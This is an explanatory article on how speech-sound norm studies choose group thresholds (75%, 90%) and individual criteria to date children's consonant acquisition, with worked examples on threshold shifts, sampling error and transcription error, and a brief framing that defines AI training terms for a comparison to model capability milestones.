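# Speech-sound norms and AI capability milestones: how thresholds decide when a skill counts as acquired

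## How do speech researchers decide the age at which a sound is acquired?

Speech-sound norms are tables that give, for each sound of a language, the age at which a set share of children, usually 75% or 90%, say it correctly. Speech-language pathologists use the norms to judge whether a child's speech is late and to choose which sounds to work on. A current table for American English puts the *s* of *sun* at four years and the *r* of *red* at five. These ages depend on the test used, the children tested, and two decisions about how much success is enough.

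People who study artificial intelligence also try to determine when skills are acquired, and they face the same decisions but count something other than children. A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and *training* sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them in response to examples or scored attempts at tasks. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Training starts from a random point, the *training seed*, and developers who repeat it with different seeds get separately trained copies of the same design. A trained model's output is usually partly random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Each attempt is a *sampled run*. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Whether the speech method can date a model's skills depends largely on which of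 these takes the place of the children, so it helps to understand the children's role in that method first.

### The steps of a norm study

Researchers first recruit children in age bands, often six months wide. In most studies they test each child once, so the three-year-olds and the five-year-olds are different children. Of the 64 norm studies that McLeod and Crowe (2018) reviewed in *Children's Consonant Acquisition in 27 Languages*, 52 were cross-sectional in this way, ten followed the same children over time, and two did both. Cross-sectional studies show that older groups do better than younger ones, but they don't track any child learning a sound, so the ages they report describe groups. The samples in the review ranged from 10 to 7,602 children, with a median of about 148, and researchers divided each sample among the age bands, so the groups can be small.

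Each child names pictures. To test the *s* sound, for example, the pictures might show a sun for the start of a word, a pencil for the middle and a bus for the end. Using pictures ensures that every child attempts the same sounds, which free conversation does not, and 45 of the 64 studies tested only single words. If a child doesn't know a word, the tester can say it and ask the child to repeat it. Repeating a word may be easier than naming a picture, and McLeod and Crowe ask researchers to report how many words the children produced without this help.

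The tester transcribes the child's speech in phonetic symbols. In *The Iowa Articulation Norms Project and Its Nebraska Replication* (Smit, Hand and colleagues, 1990), school speech-language pathologists showed children photographs and made narrow transcriptions, which record fine detail such as a slightly slurred *s*. Two trained listeners can hear the same *s* differently. In 36 of the 64 studies that McLeod and Crowe reviewed, the researchers reported how well different transcribers agreed.

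Researchers then score the child's pronunciation against the way adults in the child's community say the word. The large norm studies judge each sound as either correct or incorrect (Shriberg, Gruber and Kwiatkowski, 1994). Researchers must therefore mark a lisped *s* as one or the other, even though any listener would recognise it as an attempt at *s*. Smit and colleagues found that their rules for an acceptable production seemed to affect the results for some sounds.

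One child now has several marks for *s*, some right and perhaps some wrong, and the researchers need a rule that turns them into a yes or a no. This rule, the *individual criterion*, sets what one learner must do to count as having the skill. In twenty of the studies in the review, a child had to produce the sound correctly in one word position, in five studies in two positions, and in seven in three. McLeod and Crowe could not determine the rule for 31 studies, nearly half of the total. Some researchers set a much looser rule. In *Red flags for speech impairment*, a child had acquired a sound if it turned up in spontaneous speech or if the child was "stimulable" for it, meaning able to produce it when prompted.

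Finally, the researchers calculate the share of children in each age band who meet the individual criterion. The *age of acquisition* is the age of the first band in which that share reaches the *group threshold*, the share of learners who must show a skill before it counts as acquired. If the youngest band already reaches the threshold, the study can show only that the children acquired the sound by that age, possibly well before.

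Few published ages of acquisition state both the share of children who had to produce a sound and the positions in a word where they had to produce it. The Jordanian Arabic norms described in *Identifying Stuttering in Arabic Speakers Who Stutter* state both. A consonant counted as acquired when at least 75% of the children in an age group produced it correctly at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of words.

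The choice of 75% or 90% is mostly convention. Of the 64 studies, 32 used a threshold of 75% and 36 used 90%, with some using both. A few used 80%, 83%, 85%, 95% or 100%. McLeod and Crowe left out studies that only used a threshold below 75%. They recommend that new studies report results at both 75% and 90% to allow comparison with earlier studies, which is a sensible reason but not evidence about when a child has learned to talk.

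### Two meanings of "90%"

Both cut-offs can be percentages, so a reader may not know which one "90% criterion" refers to. Suppose researchers test twenty children in each band and get ten attempts at *s* from every child. The numbers below are invented. In the usual notation for ages, 4;6 means four years and six months.

| Age band | Children right on more than half of their attempts | Children right on at least 90% of their attempts | Share of all attempts that are right |
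|---|---|---|---|
| 3;0–3;5 | 60% | 25% | 57% |
| 3;6–3;11 | 75% | 40% | 68% |
| 4;0–4;5 | 90% | 55% | 79% |
| 4;6–4;11 | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| 5;0–5;5 | 100% | 85% | 93% |
| 5;6–5;11 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

The same children can have four different ages of acquisition for *s*, depending on the criterion. If 90% of children must pass, and a child passes by being right more than half the time, the age is 4;0. If each child must instead be right 90% of the time, it rises to 5;6. Keeping that requirement for each child but needing only 75% of children to pass gives 4;6. Ignoring individual children and requiring 90% of all attempts to be right gives 5;0. Any of these could be published as the age at which children say *s* "at the 90% level".

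Documents written for the public use the 90% figure in more than one of these senses. Capistrano Unified School District's *The Development of Speech Sounds in Children*, a chart for parents and teachers, gives the ages at which 90% of boys and girls can articulate each consonant, which is a group threshold. Its only mention of an individual criterion is a parenthetical note that the children can do so "probably in all positions". Charles Sturt University's *Summary of speech acquisition* reports that five-year-olds produce consonants correctly at least 90% of the time, which describes accuracy and sets no required share of children.

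The percentage of consonants correct measures that second kind of accuracy. It is the number of consonants a child says correctly divided by the number in the sample. McLeod and Crowe found an average of 93.8% at age five, across studies of several languages. A child can score that high and still get a particular sound wrong every time. WiscLab's *Acquisition and developmental descriptions of consonants and vowels*, the documentation for a speech laboratory's collection of data, includes a count of the sounds in words that first-graders use. The *th* of *thin* makes up less than 1% of all consonants in that count, so a child who always missed it could still say about 99% of consonants correctly.

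WiscLab also warns against treating a popular grouping of consonants as a norm for age of acquisition. In 1993 Shriberg divided the English consonants into an "early 8", a "middle 8" and a "late 8", names that suggest an order of acquisition. Shriberg ranked the consonants by how often 64 children with delayed speech, aged three to six, said them correctly in conversation. The early group averaged over 75% correct, the middle group between 25% and 75%, and the late group less than 25%. The ranking did not use the ages at which children acquired the sounds, and WiscLab suggests that "easy", "medium" and "hard" would be better names.

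### The early norms and Sander's bars

The oldest study in McLeod and Crowe's review is *Speech Sounds of Young Children*, which Wellman and three colleagues published at the University of Iowa in 1931. They tested children from two to six years old. Poole followed in 1934 with 140 children between three and a half and seven and a half, and Templin in 1957 with 480 children between three and eight. Clinicians used the resulting ages for decades, though the ages did not all mean the same thing. *Speech Development*, an article on the fifth year of life, presents Poole's sequence as a prediction for all children, "100% of them". Templin's ages, as listed in *Phonological Treatment Efficacy and Developmental Norms* (Gierut, Morrisette and colleagues, 1996), reflect a 75% criterion. The two sets of ages therefore differ partly because their thresholds differ.

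In his 1972 article *When Are Speech Sounds Learned?*, Sander objected to single ages because people misread them. Norms that give the age by which nearly every child says a sound are accurate for the last children to acquire it, but parents and teachers easily mistake that age for the average, which makes most children seem advanced. A norm that gave the average age would have the opposite problem if used to identify children who need help, since half of all children are later than the median. A single age therefore cannot serve both purposes, and it also does not show whether children acquire a sound at about the same age or over a span of several years.

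Sander's remedy was to draw a bar for each sound. The left end marks the median age, when half of the children produce the sound, and indicates what is typical. The right end marks the age when 90% do, which gives a benchmark for delay. The bar's length shows how widely children differ in when they acquire the sound. McLeod and Crowe point to the short bars for *p* and *m* and the long ones for *t* and *s*.

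Sander also changed what counted as producing a sound. Earlier researchers had often dated *mastery*, meaning correct production by a strict standard. Sander dated *customary production*, meaning that a child says the sound correctly more often than not. He estimated it by averaging accuracy across word positions, as WiscLab explains. If 80% of the children in an age band say *t* correctly at the start of a word, 60% in the middle and 40% at the end, the average is 60%, which is above the 50% threshold for the left end of the bar. The right end marks the age at which the same average reaches 90%.

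The averaging blends the two cut-offs. An age band in which 60% of the children say *t* correctly everywhere, while the other 40% never do, gives an average of 60%. So does a band in which every child says it correctly at the start of a word, half of them in the middle and 30% at the end. Sander's figure is therefore the same whether some children have the sound and others lack it, or all of them have part of it.

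Averaging over word positions may explain why *t* appears so late in the chart. Its bar ends at six years, while the bar for *d*, which is made with the tongue in the same place, ends at four. WiscLab suspects that this gap is an artefact of the method. American adults often say the *t* in *butter* as a quick tap and may cut off a final *t* in the throat, so a child has to learn several movements before the average can reach 90%. In a later review that averaged the 90% ages from several American studies, the age for *t* was less than three months above the age for *d*.

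Templin had tested no one under three, and by that age children already say many of the easier sounds. Sander therefore filled in the left ends of the bars with data from the 15 two-year-olds in the study by Wellman and colleagues. In a group that small, one child changes the share by almost seven percentage points, so the starting points of the earliest bars are much less certain than they look in the drawing.

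Later writers have also been unclear about the right end of the bar, which marks the age at which 90% of children *customarily* produce the sound. It requires a larger share of children than the left end but holds each child to the same lenient standard. Many summaries, including McLeod and Crowe's, describe the figure as a contrast between customary production and mastery, as though each child also had to meet a higher standard at the right end.

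### The norms in use today

Smit and colleagues tested 997 children between the ages of three and nine in Iowa and Nebraska. For each sound or group of sounds, they plotted how the share of acceptable productions rose with age. Their recommended age was generally the one at which that share reached 90%, but they made exceptions for some sounds, including *s* and *z*.

The two most recent landmarks are reviews of other researchers' studies. McLeod and Crowe reviewed 64 studies of 26,007 children, covering 27 languages and 31 countries, and found that, in general, children have acquired most consonants by the age of five. *Children's English Consonant Acquisition in the United States* (Crowe and McLeod, 2020) draws on six journal articles and nine published speech tests, with 18,907 children, and orders the sounds by mean age of acquisition at the 90% criterion. The table gives the averages,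 in months, that WiscLab copied from this review.

| Year of age | Consonants, earliest first | Mean ages in months |
|---|---|---|
| Two | *b, n, m, p, h, w, d* | 31 to 36 |
| Three | *g, k, f, t, ng, y* | 37 to 46 |
| Four | *v, j, s, ch, l, sh, z* | 51 to 57 |
| Five | *r*, *th* as in *this*, *zh* as in *measure* | 67 to 71 |
| Six | *th* as in *thin* | 77 |

Grouping by year makes some differences look larger than they are. The *d* of *dog* and the *g* of *go* are in different rows, though their average ages differ by only about one month. The averages also give every study the same weight, whatever its size. Thirteen studies contributed an age for *b*, but only three did for *zh*.

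Sources that repeat these ages describe them differently. WiscLab calls them the ages when children "reached 90% accuracy on a consonant", which seems to mean that a child gets 90% of attempts right, but the 90% in a norm study is normally a share of children. Charles Sturt University's *Learning English Consonants (United States)*, a one-page chart for the public, shows the same sounds in the same years but captions them as average ages under "50%, 75%, 90% criteria". A parent reading the chart can't tell whether an age is when a typical child acquires the sound or when about nine in ten children have acquired it.

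## How far does the age move when the threshold moves?

A parent who mistakes a sound's 90% age for its 75% age may be off by a couple of months or a couple of years, depending on the sound. If nearly all children learn a sound at about the same age, the share who can say it passes 50%, 75% and 90% in quick succession, but if some children learn it years after others, the ages for those thresholds are far apart.

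McLeod and Crowe split the ages in their review into two groups, those set at a threshold of 75% to 85% of children and those set at 90% to 100%. The table gives each group's averages for the 24 English consonants.

| Year of age | 75–85% of children (nine studies) | 90–100% of children (eight studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | *m, n, h, p, w, d, b, f, k, g, ng* | *p* |
| Three | *y, t, s, l, sh* | *b, m, d, n, h, t, k, g, w, ng, f, y* |
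| Four | *ch, z, r, zh, j, v* | *l, j, ch, s, v, sh, z* |
| Five | *th* as in *this* | *r, zh*, *th* as in *this* |
| Six | *th* as in *thin* | *th* as in *thin* |

Eleven consonants have an average age of acquisition under three at the lower thresholds, but only *p* does at the higher ones. Fifteen of the 24 consonants move up by one year, and none moves by two.

The threshold can't explain all of this difference, because the two columns draw on mostly different studies. Only two of the fifteen English studies reported ages at both levels. *Children's English Consonant Acquisition in the United States*, which also uses the 90% threshold, puts seven consonants under age three, while the right-hand column has one. Changing the set of studies can therefore shift the ages about as much as changing the threshold appears to.

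When ages come from different studies, a higher threshold sometimes goes with a lower age. For a consonant of Greek, Turkish and Xhosa made with the middle of the tongue against the palate, McLeod and Crowe found an average age of 51.5 months at the lower thresholds and under 36 months at the higher ones. That cannot happen within one study, since any age band in which 90% of children have a sound is also a band in which 75% have it. Comparing several published English tests in *Articulation Test Norms*, Wacker-Mundy and Daul also found *z* at the start of a word listed at seven years in a test with an 85% threshold and at six in a test with a 90% threshold.

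The ages of the children tested also distort the comparison. Across all 27 languages, when the youngest group in a study had already acquired a consonant, that group averaged 26 months old in studies with lower thresholds and 30 months in studies with higher ones. Some of the shift in early sounds such as *m* may therefore come from testing older children. For late sounds, the averages make the higher thresholds look less demanding than they are, because McLeod and Crowe left out results for consonants that even the oldest children tested had not acquired. They had no age to enter for these results, which made up 14.8% of the total at the higher thresholds and 8.4% at the lower ones.

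### The same children at several thresholds

A fairer comparison applies several thresholds to one group of children. *Red flags for speech impairment*, an Australian study of 1,179 children aged two to twelve, makes this possible for some common errors. These include gliding, in which a child replaces *r* or *l* with *w* or *y*, as in *wabbit*, and dropping an unstressed syllable, as in *nana* for *banana*. The researchers counted a child as gliding after five such errors, and as dropping syllables after two. Subtracting the percentage of children counted as making each error from 100% gives the percentage who were past it.

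| Age band | Past gliding | Past dropping syllables |
|---|---|---|
| 3;0–3;5 | 28.8% | 59.6% |
| 3;6–3;11 | 38.2% | 63.6% |
| 4;0–4;5 | 37.7% | 67.5% |
| 4;6–4;11 | 50.0% | 76.3% |
| 5;0–5;5 | 59.0% | 86.9% |
| 5;6–5;11 | 69.7% | 85.5% |
| 6;0–6;5 | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| 6;6–6;11 | 86.2% | 97.9% |

Half of the children are past gliding at 4;6 and three quarters at 6;0, so raising the threshold from 50% to 75% adds a year and a half. The share is still below 90% in the last age band. For dropped syllables, raising the threshold from 75% to 90% adds two years, from 4;6 to 6;6. The children, the test and the scoring are the same, so these shifts come from the threshold, apart from chance variation in bands of this size.

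### A rule for the shift

The share of children who have a skill usually follows an S-shaped curve as they get older, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100%. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic. It is easiest to handle in terms of *odds*, the share who have the skill divided by the share who don't. At 50% the odds are 1, at 75% they are 3 and at 90% they are 9. On a logistic curve the natural logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, rises in a straight line with age:

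ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (t − m)

Here p is the share of children who have the skill at age t, m is the median age, and b is the *slope*, the amount by which the log-odds rise each month. Solving for the age gives

t = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

Moving the threshold therefore moves the age by the difference in log-odds divided by the slope, b. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.20 at 90%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% adds 1.10/b months, and raising it from 75% to 90% adds the same again, for a total of 2.20/b months.

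Suppose a sound has a median age of 40 months. If the slope is 0.1 per month, 75% of children have the sound at 51 months and 90% at 62, almost two years after the median, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If the slope is 0.3, the 75% and 90% ages are 43.7 and 47.3 months. The choice then hardly matters, and a study with half-year age bands might not separate the two ages.

The gliding figures follow the rule fairly well. A straight line fitted to the eight log-odds has a slope of about 0.065 per month and reaches 50% at about 55 months. Each step, from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 90%, should then take about 17 months. That puts the 75% age at 72 months, as in the table, and the 90% age at about 89 months, or 7;5. The 90% age is extrapolated beyond the table's bands and holds only if the curve keeps its shape.

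By the same rule, changing the threshold can reverse the order in which children appear to acquire two sounds. Suppose one sound has a median of 40 months and a slope of 0.1, and another has a median of 44 months and a slope of 0.3. At the 50% threshold, the first sound comes four months earlier. At 90%, the second comes almost eleven months earlier, at 51.3 months compared with 62. *A First Step toward the Clinical Application of Landmark-Based Acoustic Analysis* reports that some studies of Mandarin find that children acquire *f* before *s* while others find the reverse, and it attributes the disagreement to the studies' criteria of 70%, 75% and 90%. This is possible if the two sounds have different slopes, but the studies also tested different children, so the criteria may not fully explain the disagreement.

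### When the steps get longer with age

On a logistic curve, the steps from 10% to 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% and 75% to 90% all take the same time, because each triples the odds. In real data, the steps often lengthen as children get older, as they do for articulation rate, the number of syllables a speaker produces per second, excluding pauses. For *Speech Development Between 30 and 119 Months in Typical Children II* (2021), Mahr, Soriano and colleagues recorded 570 children aged two and a half to nine repeating sentences. They also recorded 23 adults and set the lower edge of the adult range at 3.2 syllables per second, a rate that 21 of the adults exceeded.

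They then fitted curves to estimate when different shares of children reach that rate. The curves put 10% of children there at 41 months, 25% at 53, 50% at 75 and 75% at 99. The steps take 12, 22 and 24 months, which is far from equal. As ratios they are more even, since each age is between 1.29 and 1.42 times the one before. A pattern like this calls for a version of the rule in which the log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of age. In that version a higher threshold multiplies the age:

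new age = old age × (odds ratio)^(1/slope)

The odds ratio is the odds at the new threshold divided by the odds at the old one, so it is 3 for a move from 50% to 75% and 9 for a move from 50% to 90%. The slope is now the rise in log-odds for each unit of the logarithm of age. With a slope of 4, the 75% age is 1.32 times the median and the 90% age is 1.73 times the median, whatever the median is. The logarithmic version also suits the training steps and task lengths that researchers use to date AI models' skills, because both range over several orders of magnitude.

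For articulation rate, the average step is a factor of 1.34, or a slope of about 3.7. One more step from 99 months would put the 90% age at about 133 months, or eleven years. Mahr and colleagues tested no one that old, but their results are consistent with a late age. They simulated 10,000 sets of curves to gauge uncertainty, and in 55% of them, fewer than 90% of children had reached the adult rate before age ten.

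The paper's discussion section gives different ages for the same milestones: 72 months for 50% of children, 84 for 75% and 114 for 90%. The 84-month figure conflicts with the paper's percentile table, where the 25th percentile is 3.1 syllables per second at 84 months and reaches 3.2 at 96. The ages from the fitted curves are therefore better to quote.

The 90% age for articulation rate also has a deeper problem, because Mahr and colleagues set the adult-like rate so that about one adult in ten falls below it. If only about 90% of people ever reach a standard, the share of children who meet it rises toward 90% very slowly and may never get there. Both versions of the rule assume that the curve eventually rises to 100%. If it levels off lower, they give an age for a milestone that the group never reaches.

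The same can happen with speech sounds. Moyle (2005), in *Articulation research 2004*, reported norms for 1,013 New Zealand children aged five to eight. At eight, 19% were still developing the *th* sounds, so the share who had them was above a 75% threshold but well short of 90%. Moyle suggests that some New Zealanders accept *f* in place of *th*, in which case many of these children may be learning the accent around them. If so, testing older children would not reveal an age at which 90% have the sounds.

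### Raising the standard for each child

Changing the individual criterion, the standard that each child has to meet, can shift the age even more than changing the group threshold. Hustad, Mahr and colleagues (2021), in *Speech Development Between 30 and 119 Months in Typical Children I*, varied both. They recorded 538 children repeating single words and sentences, and two adults who did not know the child typed out what they heard. A child's score was the percentage of words that the listeners got right. The table gives the ages, in months, at which 50% and 95% of the children reach each score.

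| Words understood | Single words: 50% of children | Single words: 95% of children | Sentences: 50% of children | Sentences: 95% of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 47 | 34 | 46 |
| 75% | 49 | 87 | 46 | 61 |
| 90% | 83 | over 120 | 62 | 87 |

Raising the group threshold from 50% to 95% of children adds 16 months to the age at which strangers understand half of a child's single words. Keeping the group threshold at 50% and raising the individual criterion from half of the words to 90% adds 52 months.

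Changing the group threshold also moves the age further when the individual criterion is stricter. When a child needs only half of single words understood, 16 months separate the ages at which 50% and 95% of children meet the criterion. When the child needs three quarters understood, the gap is 38 months. In terms of the rule, the stricter criterion makes the median later and lowers the slope from about 0.18 per month to about 0.08. Sentences show the same pattern with smaller numbers, perhaps because the other words in a sentence help listeners guess the ones they miss.

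### Small differences near the top

Another drawback of a high group threshold is that it can make a small difference between two groups of children look like a long delay. The Australian researchers compared their results with *Phonological development* (2003), a study of 684 British children aged three to six. At the 90% threshold, the Australian children acquired *s* and *z* later than in the older norms, but in most age bands more than 80% of them could produce both sounds. The researchers suggest that children today may be mastering speech more slowly than children did two decades ago.

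A flatter curve means that a smaller change in the children can raise the 90% age by a year. With a slope of 0.1 per month, the share who have the sound at the original 90% age must fall from 90% to 73%, which would be a striking change in how children speak. With a slope of 0.03, it only has to fall to 86%. A share that stays in the eighties for several years implies a slope of about 0.03, at which the rise from 80% to 90% takes 27 months. If *s* and *z* have curves like that, a later 90% age could reflect quite a small change in the children, or a slightly stricter transcriber.

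The evidence on dropped syllables is stronger. In the British norms, no more than 10% of children still made this error by the age of four, whereas 32.5% of the Australian children did between 4;0 and 4;5. A gap that wide doesn't depend on the threshold, though differences between the two tests could account for some of it. The threshold does affect the length of the delay, however. At 90%, the Australian children are past the error at 6;6, two and a half years later than the British children. Between 13% and 15% of them still dropped syllables during the last year and a half of that time, so a threshold of 80% would have put the Australian age at 5;0.

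### High thresholds are harder to measure

Chance in who takes part in a study also has more effect at a high threshold. Suppose researchers test n children near the age in question, and the true share who have the sound is p. The share they observe will miss the true one by a typical amount, the *standard error*, equal to √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert an error in the share into an error in the age, divide it by the speed at which the share is rising, which on a logistic curve is b × p(1 − p) per month. This gives

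standard error of the age = 1 / (b√(np(1 − p)))

The observed share is a little more accurate at 90% than at 50%, but the curve is almost three times flatter there, so the same error in the share produces a much larger error in the age. The standard error of a 90% age is therefore 1.7 times that of a median age, and the standard error of a 99% age is five times as large as the median's. The table gives the figures for the sound with a median of 40 months and a slope of 0.1. The last column gives the number of children researchers would need to estimate each age as precisely as they can estimate the median with 50 children.

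| Group threshold | Age in months | Standard error with 50 children, in months | Children needed to match the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 75% | 51 | 3.3 | 67 |
| 90% | 62 | 4.7 | 139 |
| 95% | 69 | 6.5 | 263 |
| 99% | 86 | 14.2 | 1,263 |

The last row is optimistic. With 50 children, the only results near 99% are 49 out of 50 (98%) and 50 out of 50, so a single child decides whether the group has passed. The formula also treats the slope as known and uses only the children near the threshold. Researchers who fit a curve to all ages can get a better estimate, because the younger children help locate the curve, but that estimate depends on choosing a curve with the right shape at the top end.

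The articulation-rate study did fit curves to all ages, but its later milestones are still less certain. Mahr and colleagues give a 95% interval of 71 to 80 months for the age at which half of the children reach the adult rate, and 92 to 110 months for the age at which three quarters do. The second interval is twice as wide, although the formula predicts it would be only about 15% wider with the same slope and number of children. Most of the extra width probably comes from having fewer older children (101 six-year-olds but only 43 children aged eight or nine) and from the slow growth of articulation rate at that age. This problem can easily arise in norm studies, since a stricter threshold moves the milestone towards the oldest ages, where researchers may have tested few children.

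The share of children who say a sound correctly can fall back below a threshold by chance. In the New Zealand norms, 96% of girls said *s* correctly at five, 88% at five and a half and 97% at six. If the age of acquisition is the first band to reach 90%, these girls had acquired *s* by five. If the share must also stay above 90% from then on, the age is six. Moyle's possible explanations include the loss of baby teeth, examiners being more lenient with younger children, and random fluctuation. If the sample was spread evenly over the half-year bands, each band had roughly 70 or 80 girls. A true share of 90% would then have a standard error of about three and a half percentage points, so a dip to 88% is unremarkable. With a 75% threshold, the dip would not have changed the age.

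## What moves the age when the threshold stays the same?

Two studies can both require 90% of children to say a sound and still report ages that are years apart. The table below shows how much the ages for six consonants vary across American studies. The ages come from WiscLab's copy of the figures in *Children's English Consonant Acquisition in the United States* and all use the 90% threshold. The standard deviation measures how far the studies' ages typically lie from their average. The last column shows the average gap between the ages from two studies picked at random, which is 1.13 times the standard deviation if the ages follow a bell curve.

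| Consonant | Mean age in months | Standard deviation | Earliest and latest | Average gap between two studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 33.2 | 6.9 | 24 to 48 | 8 |
| *f* | 38.3 | 6.3 | 24 to 48 | 7 |
| *t* | 38.5 | 9.2 | 24 to 60 | 10 |
| *s* | 51.3 | 16.3 | 24 to 84 | 18 |
| *r* | 66.6 | 18.6 | 30 to 96 | 21 |
| *th* as in *thin* | 77.0 | 7.4 | 72 to 96 | 8 |

Ages for *s* range from two years in one study to seven in another, but a single study can set either extreme. The earliest age for *l* is also 24 months, but the other eleven studies of *l* must average between 56 and 57 months to produce the published mean. The average gap is therefore a better guide than the range, and for *s* and *r* it is still a year and a half or more. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% adds 11 months when the slope is 0.1 per month, and it added about 17 months for gliding, so for *s* and *r* choosing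 a different study can matter as much as choosing a different threshold.

Estimates of the age of acquisition vary most for *r*, *s* and *z*, which have the three largest standard deviations among all 24 consonants. Late acquisition alone doesn't explain this, since *th* comes last and its studies agree fairly well. Children often distort *r*, *s* and *z*, with a lisp or a weak *r*, which leaves more to the tester's judgement. That may partly explain the spread, but the review attributes the variation to differences in tests, criteria and groups of children together, and its averages can't separate their effects.

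### The words on the test

Connected speech can't explain much of the American spread, because the review considered only sounds in single words. It matters more in the international literature, where 11 of the 64 studies that McLeod and Crowe reviewed used only connected speech and seven used both connected speech and single words. Edwards and Beckman (2008) point out in *Methodological questions in studying consonant acquisition* that connected speech is closer to what children ultimately need to do, but a listener may not be able to tell which word the child was attempting.

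Single-word tests have a different weakness, which is that the choice of word can affect the result. The large norm studies typically use one word for each consonant in each position. Edwards and Beckman recorded two- and three-year-olds repeating familiar words in the language they were learning, which was English, Cantonese, Greek or Japanese. Children were more accurate when the first consonant was followed by a vowel that often follows it in their language. In English, the frequency of the consonant-vowel combination accounted for 46% of the variation in accuracy. A child who says the *k* of *cup* correctly but misses the *g* of *girl* may therefore have trouble with the vowel in *girl* and not with *g* in general.

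Shorter words were easier too. The difference was 10.7 percentage points in Cantonese, 6.2 in Japanese and 2.1 in English, and it was not statistically significant in Greek. If each child is marked on a single word, and assuming a slope of 0.1 per month, a difference of 10.7 points corresponds to about four months of age near the 50% threshold and more than eight months near 90%. The English difference would correspond to about two months at most.

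Saying a word for a child to repeat may also shift the ages. Edwards and Beckman cite two studies in which children pronounced consonants more accurately when imitating and three that found no difference. If imitation helps, it helps the youngest children most, because they know the fewest words and need the most prompts. The ages for early sounds would then be too low, while those for late sounds would change little. Edwards and Beckman avoided the problem by having every child repeat the same recorded words, but their results apply only to imitated words.

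### How many positions in the word?

A child can say a sound at the start of a word long before saying it at the end. In McLeod and Crowe's review, most studies that stated a rule required a correct production in only one position, but some required two or three, which can greatly change how many children pass. Suppose that at a certain age 95% of children say a sound correctly at the start of a word, 90% in the middle and 80% at the end. At least 95% pass if any one position is enough, but only 65% to 80% pass if all three are required, depending on how often the same children fail in more than one position. The average across positions is 88%, just short of the threshold.

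For the same children and the same 90% threshold, the lenient rule gives an age that has already passed, while the strict rule gives one that may be years away. The strict age cannot be earlier than the age for the hardest position.

The same rule also means different things in different languages. Cantonese has only two positions to test. In Xhosa, consonants rarely begin or end a word, so one study tested them only in the middle. Even in English, no word begins with *ng*.

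### The case of *t*

Averaging over positions could by itself produce the two-year gap between *t* and *d* in Sander's chart. Even if every child says *t* correctly at the start and end of a word, 70% must also say it correctly in the middle for the three positions to average 90%. If every child says it correctly at the start, and the middle and end are equally hard, both must reach 85%. The age for *t* is then mostly the age at which children manage its harder positions.

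American adults tap the *t* in words like *water*, release it through the nose in *button*, and release it around the sides of the tongue in *bottle*. Klein and Altman (2002), in *The acquisition of medial /t, d/ allophones in bisyllabic contexts*, followed four children between the ages of two and five for 38 months to see when they learned these variants. All four produced a plain *t* in words with the stress on the second syllable, such as *hotel*. Their taps were inconsistent, and none learned the releases in *button* and *bottle*. Four children are too few for a norm, but the result fits *Development of phonetic variants (allophones) in 2-year-olds learning American English* (2015), in which two-year-olds produced tapped, unreleased and glottal versions of *t* and *d* less often than adults did.

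A tester who listens only to the start of words might date *t* to age two. One who averages across word positions might get six, as Sander did, and one who insists on every adult variant might find that the oldest children tested still lack the sound. American adults tap the *d* in *ladder* as well as the *t* in *water*, yet *d* gets an earlier age, probably because a tap sounds much more like *d* than like *t*. A plain *t* in *water* is therefore further from the adult form than a plain *d* in *ladder*, and a strict transcriber may mark it wrong.

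The late age for *t* has influenced later research. According to WiscLab, Kent sorted the consonants into four sets in 1992 by the right-hand ends of Sander's bars, and explained each set by the movements it requires. He put *t* in a later set than *d*, though both need a similar tongue movement. In 2018 Kuruvilla-Dugdale and colleagues turned the sets into a scale of phonetic complexity, with 5 points for *t* and 4 for *d*. They used it to compare how well listeners understood simple and complex words spoken by people with the nerve disease ALS. If WiscLab is right about Sander's averaging, the scale rates *t* as more complex than *d* because of a quirk in how the sounds were scored in 1972.

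### Who decides what is correct?

Shriberg and colleagues found that researchers vary considerably in how they define, apply and report the adult standard that children must meet. Dialect is one reason. In 26 of the 64 studies in the international review, researchers did not report the children's dialect, so readers can't tell whether a child marked wrong made an error or copied the adults at home, as may have happened with *th* in New Zealand.

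Other differences in background may matter less. *The Iowa Articulation Norms Project and Its Nebraska Replication* found that the state, living in a town or the country, and the parents' education didn't influence the results, though boys and girls differed in some of the preschool groups. But because Iowa and Nebraska are neighbours, comparing them can't reveal much about the effect of dialect.

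Listeners disagree even when they share a standard. In Edwards and Beckman's research, two trained transcribers agreed on 90% of the English consonants and 89% of the Japanese ones. Untrained listeners varied more. When a phonetician marked an *s* as wrong, the English speakers among them agreed 94% of the time and the Japanese speakers only 64% of the time. Disagreements tend to involve sounds that fall between two categories, so a forced choice between correct and incorrect hides progress. Some children make a consistent difference between *s* and *th* that instruments can measure but listeners can't hear. Listeners may also accept a sound that differs measurably from the adult one. *A First Step toward the Clinical Application of Landmark-Based Acoustic Analysis* cites research that puts acquisition of the Mandarin *s* at age four and a half, judged by ear, and acoustic measurements in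 which five-year-olds' *s* still differed from that of adults.

Errors in transcription do more damage at a high threshold. Suppose that one word decides each child's mark, and that the transcriber makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the child was right or wrong. If p is the true share of children who say the sound correctly, the share that the researchers observe is

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

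Transcription errors can change the measured age. If transcribers mark correct sounds as wrong and wrong sounds as correct at the same rate e, an observed share T requires a true share of (T − e)/(1 − 2e). With an error rate of 5%, at which two independent transcribers would agree about 90% of the time, an observed 75% requires a true share of 78%, and an observed 90% requires 94%. At a logistic slope of 0.1 per month, these errors delay the 75% age by a month and a half and the 90% age by more than six months. With an error rate of 10%, the group would reach the 90% threshold only when every child had the sound. Real errors are probably less symmetrical, and a lenient transcriber would lower the measured age.

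### Ages that come in steps

Because researchers group children into age bands, they can report only the ages where the bands begin or end. WiscLab's table gives an earliest and a latest age for each of 24 consonants, 48 ages in all. Of these, 42 are whole years, and all but one, the latest age for *ng* (55 months), are multiples of six months.

The share of children who pass in an age band is roughly the share who pass at its middle. If researchers label each band by its youngest age, the reported age can therefore be up to half a band too early or too late. Two studies of identical children with year-wide bands could differ by almost twelve months just because their bands start at different points. Labeling a band by its oldest age instead would add another year.

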